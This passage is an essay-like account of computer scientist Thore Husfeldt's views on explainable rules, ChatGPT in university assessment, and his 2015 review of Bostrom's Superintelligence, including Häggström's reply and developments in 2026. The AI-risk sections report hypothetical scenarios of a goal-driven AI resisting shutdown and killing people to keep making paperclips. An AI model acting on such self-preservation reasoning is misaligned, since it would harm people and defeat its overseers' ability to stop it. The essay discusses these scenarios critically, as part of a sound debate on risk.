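But the age rule withholds rights from some mature 17-year-olds and grants them to some immature 19-year-olds, and the people it misclassifies gain little from understanding it. Husfeldt answered that explainability is valuable in itself. If so, accuracy is only one aim among several, and a society can knowingly accept some errors in exchange for a rule that everybody understands. One could add that measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare with. People disagree about what makes someone mature enough to vote or sign a contract, so the simple rule may give up less accuracy than it seems to.

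This works well for the age of majority, partly because the errors are mild. A 17-year-old who is already mature enough only has to wait. When a program looks for tumours in medical scans, an error can kill a patient, and many patients would accept a program that nobody can explain if it missed fewer tumours. Even if explainability is valuable in itself, it may not outweigh accuracy there. The argument needs some account of how to weigh the two, which the example doesn't provide.

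The example also mixes explainability with equal treatment. A government could publish a questionnaire on maturity, with the points for each answer and the pass mark. Every citizen could then get a full explanation of their result, but many would still object to the test as intrusive or unfair. They would be objecting to something other than a lack of explainability.

An explainable rule need not be as simple as an age limit. The Gale–Shapley method can process a million applications, and Anna can still be told, briefly and truthfully, that she was rejected because physics filled its places with applicants it ranked higher. But if a computer program produced that ranking in a way nobody can follow, the stable matching would not help her understand it.

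### GPT and the value of assessments

On 17 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Husfeldt and his colleague Stefan Heinrich presented their insights on it to the computer science department in Copenhagen. The dean of education, Pernille Rydén, announced two more discussions with him and other teachers for March. In *ChatGPT* (2023), an IT University of Copenhagen newsletter, Rydén wrote that the university would not ban chatbots from all exams, because whether to allow them depended on the context. She said the existing rules against cheating still applied, and compared using ChatGPT on an assignment to having another person answer it. But she thought it nearly impossible to stop students from using it while they prepared, so the university might need new forms of assessment.

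In April 2023 the academic John Danaher interviewed Husfeldt for episode 105 of his podcast, *Philosophical Disquisitions*. Husfeldt outlined four models of what a university education is for and considered how GPT disrupts them. They then focused on the signalling theory of higher education.

According to this theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, a degree is valuable partly because it signals to employers that the graduate is able and persistent, qualities they cannot easily observe. The signal works only if the degree is harder to get for people who lack those qualities. What the students learned matters less, and in the purest version of the theory it doesn't matter at all.

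Text generators weaken such signals by making good work easy for everyone to produce. Suppose that half the students in a class are strong, and that 90 percent of the strong students and 20 percent of the weak ones can write a good essay at home. An employer who sees a good essay can then be 82 percent sure that a strong student wrote it. If a chatbot lets 85 percent of the weak students write a good essay, the class produces more good essays, but the employer can be only 51 percent sure. That is close to the 50 percent the employer would assume without seeing an essay.

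The damage depends on the form of assessment. Oral exams and supervised exams without computers keep their value as signals. If the university can't enforce a ban on chatbots for work done at home, the ban does little and puts the students who obey it at a disadvantage. In early 2023 teachers could still hope to spot some generated answers by their mistakes, which Rydén's newsletter mentioned, but this has become harder as the models have improved.

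A university could also allow chatbots and grade how well students use them. Rydén expected that students would have to learn to choose, use and evaluate such tools. Grades could then become informative again, but they would measure a different skill, and employers who want to know whether a graduate can reason without help would still need other evidence.

Signalling is only part of what an exam does. In 2007, LUNA attributed to Husfeldt the view that exams are central to learning because students work towards them. Moving an exam into a supervised room restores the signal, but a student who has let a chatbot do the weekly exercises will still have practised less.

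## Writing on AI risk since 2015

In 2015, well before chatbots reached his university's exams, Husfeldt reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for *Filosofisk tidskrift*, a Swedish philosophy journal. The ten-page review appeared in the fourth issue that year, and an English version, "The Monster in the Library of Turing", was on his personal blog by April. He doesn't say in the review why he took up the subject or whether the journal asked him to. Besides Bostrom's book, he cites a 2006 paper on AI and global risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, and a book on evolution by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The review's central image comes from a short story by Jorge Luis Borges.

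### The obedient machine

Husfeldt agrees with Bostrom in much of the essay. He grants that nobody has a good definition of intelligence, and provisionally defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent much smarter than the best human minds in every intellectual activity, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. Such an agent would be dangerous if it were very good at reaching goals and took its orders literally, even if it had no ill will or consciousness.

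Bostrom's example is a machine told to make paperclips, which might turn everything into paperclips, including people. Given a more careful order, it might first convert the solar system into microprocessors to make itself more intelligent and therefore better at making paperclips. Husfeldt preferred Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who tells an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub and nearly drowns because the broom doesn't stop. He suggested that a superintelligent broom would have killed the apprentice and thrown the body into the tub, since a body is 70 percent water. He didn't think such stories were silly, because the difficulty of specifying exactly what you want also makes programs hard to write and laws hard to draft.

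He also accepted that the obvious remedies are weak. Companies or armies in a race have little reason to stop. An AI can be shut down only if there is a way to do it and somebody has the authority. Anyone who tries to write down human values runs into old disputes, such as whether it is in an alcoholic's interest to get alcohol. He liked the idea of designing an AI to crave cryptographic puzzles that people have already solved, presumably so that its makers could reward it with the answers.

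### The Library of Turing

Husfeldt reads Bostrom as tacitly assuming functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what it does. If functionalism is right, a good enough simulation of a brain would itself be a mind, and questions about intelligence are ultimately questions about computation.

Borges had imagined a library of every possible book in a fixed format. Almost all of them are gibberish, and the librarians despair of finding anything. In the Library of Turing, every book contains the text of a computer program in Lisp, an early language of AI research. Most crash or do nothing useful. One prints a greeting. Another is Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which keeps a conversation going by turning the user's sentences into questions. Since the library contains every algorithm, one book must contain a program that describes Einstein's brain and answers any question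 as Einstein would have. It might consist largely of a map of his neural connections. Biologists have had such a map for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s.

Husfeldt agreed with Bostrom that the library also contains a monster, something far smarter than Einstein's brain. Otherwise, Einstein's brain would be close to the best problem solver that logic permits, and evolution would have produced it in a few million generations. Husfeldt found that unlikely and rather smug to believe.

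It is tempting to conclude that a computer working its way along the shelves will reach the monster sooner or later. Husfeldt called this a fallacy, and used about the simplest program there is to show why:

`(print "Hello, world!")`

This program has 23 characters. Lisp uses an alphabet of at most 128 characters, so there are 128^13, or about 2.5 × 10^27, possible texts of only 13 characters. A computer that had performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, would have taken about 4.4 × 10^26 steps. At one step per text, it would have finished all texts of 12 characters and about a sixth of those with 13. It would need about 10^32 years to cover all texts of 23 characters. A million such computers running since the Big Bang would have got fewer than three characters further than one.

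A real search would be even harder, because it would have to run each program and judge the result, and nobody knows how to write a reliable test for superintelligence.

Husfeldt thought there were ways to find a program other than exhaustive search. Evolution reached the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, through mutation and selection in environments that favoured cognition. A path of small improvements therefore leads through the library, but people don't know how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. One could try to breed intelligent programs in simulated competitive worlds, but he objected in a footnote that engineers would have to simulate a whole environment and all the brains in it, instead of just one brain. AI researchers in the 1960s may have believed that symbolic reasoning had put them on such a path, but the field had since left it for statistical methods like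 machine learning, which did not aim to model cognition. He thought these methods were an unlikely route.

This pessimism came from the theory of computation. After a generation of serious research, nobody had found anything better than exhaustive search for many innocent-looking problems. In a footnote, Husfeldt named P ≠ NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis as formal versions of this claim. He called the main conclusion of this research bleak: "for most computational problems we don't know what to do".

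The step from there to superintelligence is loose, because complexity theory describes how running time grows with input size. The search for one superintelligent program is a single task with no input size to vary, so neither hypothesis implies anything about how long it will take. Husfeldt saw this gap. He wrote that if his perspective was right, superintelligence deserved no more worry than overpopulation on Venus, but that he might be wrong, and was betting the future of civilisation on the hardness of a problem he could not even define.

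If Bostrom was right, humanity would soon be dead unless it invested in his research agenda. Husfeldt compared the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because the possible gain is infinite. The comparison can also count against Bostrom's argument, since many philosophers reject any reasoning in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decides everything. Husfeldt concluded only that it might be wise to take Bostrom's concern seriously. That conclusion doesn't require infinite stakes, only a non-negligible chance that Husfeldt was wrong, and he gave no reason to think the chance was negligible.

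He also thought some of the research was worth doing even if no dangerous superintelligence ever appears. Algorithms already chose people's news, set their insurance premiums and filtered their potential spouses, so a formal account of human values would be immediately useful. Program verification, proving that a program meets its specification, had turned out to be very hard even for short programs. Game theory and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result, might help with a machine's incentives. He doubted whether these fields would accept superintelligence as a proper topic, and suspected that their acceptance would depend partly on funding.

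Husfeldt speculated that Bostrom's book might still change research through politics. If the public came to see general AI as a threat, scientists would have to move it from the "Aims" of their research plans to "Ethical considerations", next to animal experiments and dangerous viruses.

### Häggström's reply

On 16 April 2015, in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström (2015) praised the essay before disagreeing with it. He wrote that Husfeldt, unlike nearly every other critic of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, attacked no straw men and committed no obvious fallacy. The two agreed that the library contains a superintelligent program and that brute force will not find it. In Dennett's terms, which Häggström borrowed, such programs are presumably "Vast" in number, far more numerous than the particles in the observable universe, but "Vanishing" as a share of the library.

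Husfeldt and Häggström disagreed about how much the library's structure helps. If the library had no structure, reading one book would give no clue to where the good ones are, and no method would beat exhaustive search. But then nobody could write useful programs either. Häggström recalled that William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, had tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible by tacitly assuming that the search space has no structure. Husfeldt had not assumed this and had openly allowed for methods better than brute force. Häggström concluded that Husfeldt was left with only an intuition that those methods would not be good enough.

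Häggström had the opposite intuition. He too expected that P does not equal NP, but didn't see why that should matter so much, since people accomplish a great deal without fast algorithms for NP-hard problems. Nature had produced the brain, he argued, and programmers can imitate natural selection and also use their own intelligence to make large, deliberate jumps. He thought there was a good chance of superintelligence before the end of the century, and perhaps much sooner.

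Häggström has the stronger argument on P versus NP. A proof of NP-hardness gives reason for pessimism about algorithms that must succeed on every input, but much less about solving problems in practice. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow observes that good tools can now often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems such as satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. He treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas textbooks once implied that one should give up.

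One commenter on Häggström's blog, a mathematician, took the point about structure further. Anyone can in principle follow any proof, however hard it was to find, so mathematical reasoning may be universal, much as one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. To the commenter, this suggested that a rather short program could serve as a core, and that people could add layers to it until they reached a monster. Exhaustive search is already infeasible at 13 characters, so the suggestion matters only if people can find the core by thinking and then improve it step by step.

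### The cost of simulating a brain

Häggström found one passage in Husfeldt's essay misleading. Bostrom had written that once researchers can automatically emulate small quantities of brain tissue, the remaining problem is scaling. Husfeldt had answered that to him, scaling is the problem. Because the essay was about exponential growth, this seemed to imply that the resources needed to emulate a brain grow exponentially with its size. Häggström expected them to grow linearly, or at worst as a low-degree polynomial.

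In the comments below the post, Husfeldt wrote that he had claimed neither that brain simulation takes exponential time nor that it is feasible. He had picked the passage as the most blatant sign that Bostrom cared little about scaling. For a rough estimate, he assumed that the brain has 10^9 neurons and that the cost of simulating it grows with the square of their number, as it would if every neuron could affect every other. One step of the simulation would then take 10^18 operations, which is a second's work for a billion computers. At 100 steps a second, simulating Einstein's brain would need 100 billion computers, and the result might do nothing but "drool, intellectually speaking". He added that there was already a perfectly pleasant way of producing new brains.

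Another commenter asked why the cost should be quadratic. Each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, so a step should take about 1,000 operations per neuron, and the cost is linear. A third comment put the human brain at 10^11 neurons, a hundred times the number in the estimate. The two corrections pull in opposite directions, as the number of computers needed at 100 steps a second shows:

| Neurons | Every neuron affects every other | 1,000 connections per neuron |
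|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 10^11 | 10^15 | 10 million |

Ten million of these computers together perform 10^16 operations a second. About ten of the chips in current AI data centres can do that much arithmetic, although moving the data would slow them down.

The essay's author conceded that he had no reason for assuming quadratic time. He had only wanted an example of a task that is infeasible without being NP-hard. Such tasks exist, but under the linear estimate this one no longer looks infeasible. His other reservation was that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, let alone in one operation per step, or how to read off the contents of a human brain. That reservation holds up better. The reply about 1,000 connections also assumed the simplest possible neurons.

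Another exchange concerned what the brain has to do with the library. One reader thought that working out the brain's wiring was the real counterpart of finding the right book, and that it too would probably lead to a combinatorial explosion. The reply was that this is copying, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the original. Somebody who has a book to copy doesn't need to search for it. But as the same reader remarked, a copied human brain need not be anything spectacular, so copying avoids the search only for intelligence up to the human level.

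### Killer robots and surveillance

Husfeldt returned to the subject in March 2017, when the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh was a guest on *Cast IT*. According to the IT University of Copenhagen, they discussed the fair allocation of donated kidneys, self-driving cars and the ethics of algorithmic decisions. They also discussed autonomous weapons and the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. The university's notes don't record Husfeldt's views on these topics.

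His views are clearer in *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?"), an interview two years later with the university's press adviser (Arildsen, 2019). He considered runaway robots still far off. The AI of the time could handle narrow tasks such as chess, but it could not handle tasks without a clear definition or set itself new ones. General AI had proved harder than researchers expected, partly because they had misjudged what intelligence is. In 1950 they thought that chess was a good measure of it and that recognising faces was trivial, since one-year-olds can do it, but chess turned out to be much easier to program than face recognition.

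He still took the paperclip story seriously. A computer ordered to make a million paperclips cannot do so if it no longer exists, and people are the greatest threat to its existence. He said it will therefore kill everybody before making the first paperclip, unless someone tells it not to. He called the example absurd, but thought that for the first time in history there was potential for something like it. He also returned to his 2015 speculation that applicants for AI grants might have to address safety in their research plans, as researchers on infectious diseases already do.

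Husfeldt worried more that people whose values he did not share would use AI as a weapon. Digital technology already allowed surveillance far beyond what the East German regime could manage, and such surveillance is hard to argue against because it can also do good. Suppose a man drinks three large beers in an hour and gets into his car. His credit card, phone and car lock leave enough traces for somebody to stop him before he drives, and few people would put his privacy above the lives of the schoolchildren he might run over. Husfeldt answered that people under constant watch have in a sense become robots themselves. This can happen without a catastrophe involving superhuman machines, so it is a different danger from the one Bostrom describes and is not evidence against Bostrom's.

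Husfeldt has made no known later public statement on AI risk. His 2023 conversation about GPT dealt with universities, so his current view of the 2015 argument is unknown.

### The essay and the AI of 2026

Machine learning, the route that Husfeldt thought unlikely, has since gone further than any other. It works by following a gradient, though a different one from evolution's. A neural network computes its output using a huge number of adjustable weights, which are random at first. For each batch of examples, the computer measures the error and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. If a network had a billion weights with only two possible values each, an exhaustive search would have to consider 2^1,000,000,000 candidates, whereas a training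 step takes a few operations per weight for each word or so of text.

This procedure does not guarantee the best weights. One of the 2015 commenters called the choice of weights "an NP problem", and finding the best ones is NP-hard in general. In practice, training finds weights that are good enough, which is the kind of success Häggström had in mind. The idea of a short core has also held up, because the code that trains a large model is tiny compared with the weights it produces. Husfeldt was right that the method isn't designed to model cognition, but that has mattered less than he expected.

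One of the essay's sample questions for the simulated Einstein was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

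Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) noted that some people wonder whether this is the beginning of superintelligence. One proof cannot settle that by the essay's definition, since a superintelligence has to surpass the best minds at everything, and a mathematician guided this work. Husfeldt had not made proving the hypothesis a threshold either. His simulated Einstein only had to answer as Einstein would have, and Einstein never proved it. The proof is evidence against the narrower claim that little can be expected of statistical methods.

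The refutation of ETH in October 2026 removed one of the two hypotheses in the essay's footnote. The essay's argument is less affected, because P versus NP is still open and many problems are as hard as before. The best algorithms for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, still take about 2^(n/2) steps. Computational Complexity notes that the new result is far from giving subexponential algorithms for everything in NP.

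The new method does not speed up the search through the library either. One can describe the search as guessing a program, running it on some tests and accepting it if it passes. If this takes T steps in all, the new method can replace the guessing, but the exponent of its running time grows almost as fast as T. In exhaustive search the exponent is only the length of the program in bits, which is normally far smaller than T because T includes the whole running time of the tests.

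Unguided search is therefore as hopeless as it was in 2015. A supercomputer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have finished the texts of 16 characters, but the greeting has 23. These numbers are no argument against systems that learn, because AI has not advanced by searching the library faster. Häggström disputed the premise that nobody knows how to follow a promising path through the library, and that premise is now in doubt. It is still unknown whether the present path leads as far as the monster.

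The program verification that Husfeldt recommended has since become harder in one respect. Lean can check 17 million lines of proof that no person has read, because the statement they are meant to prove is exact, but nobody has an equally exact statement of how an AI model should behave. Researchers can also now obtain powerful programs that they cannot read. As Computational Complexity points out, people do not understand how neural networks compute what they do and can mostly study only their inputs and outputs.
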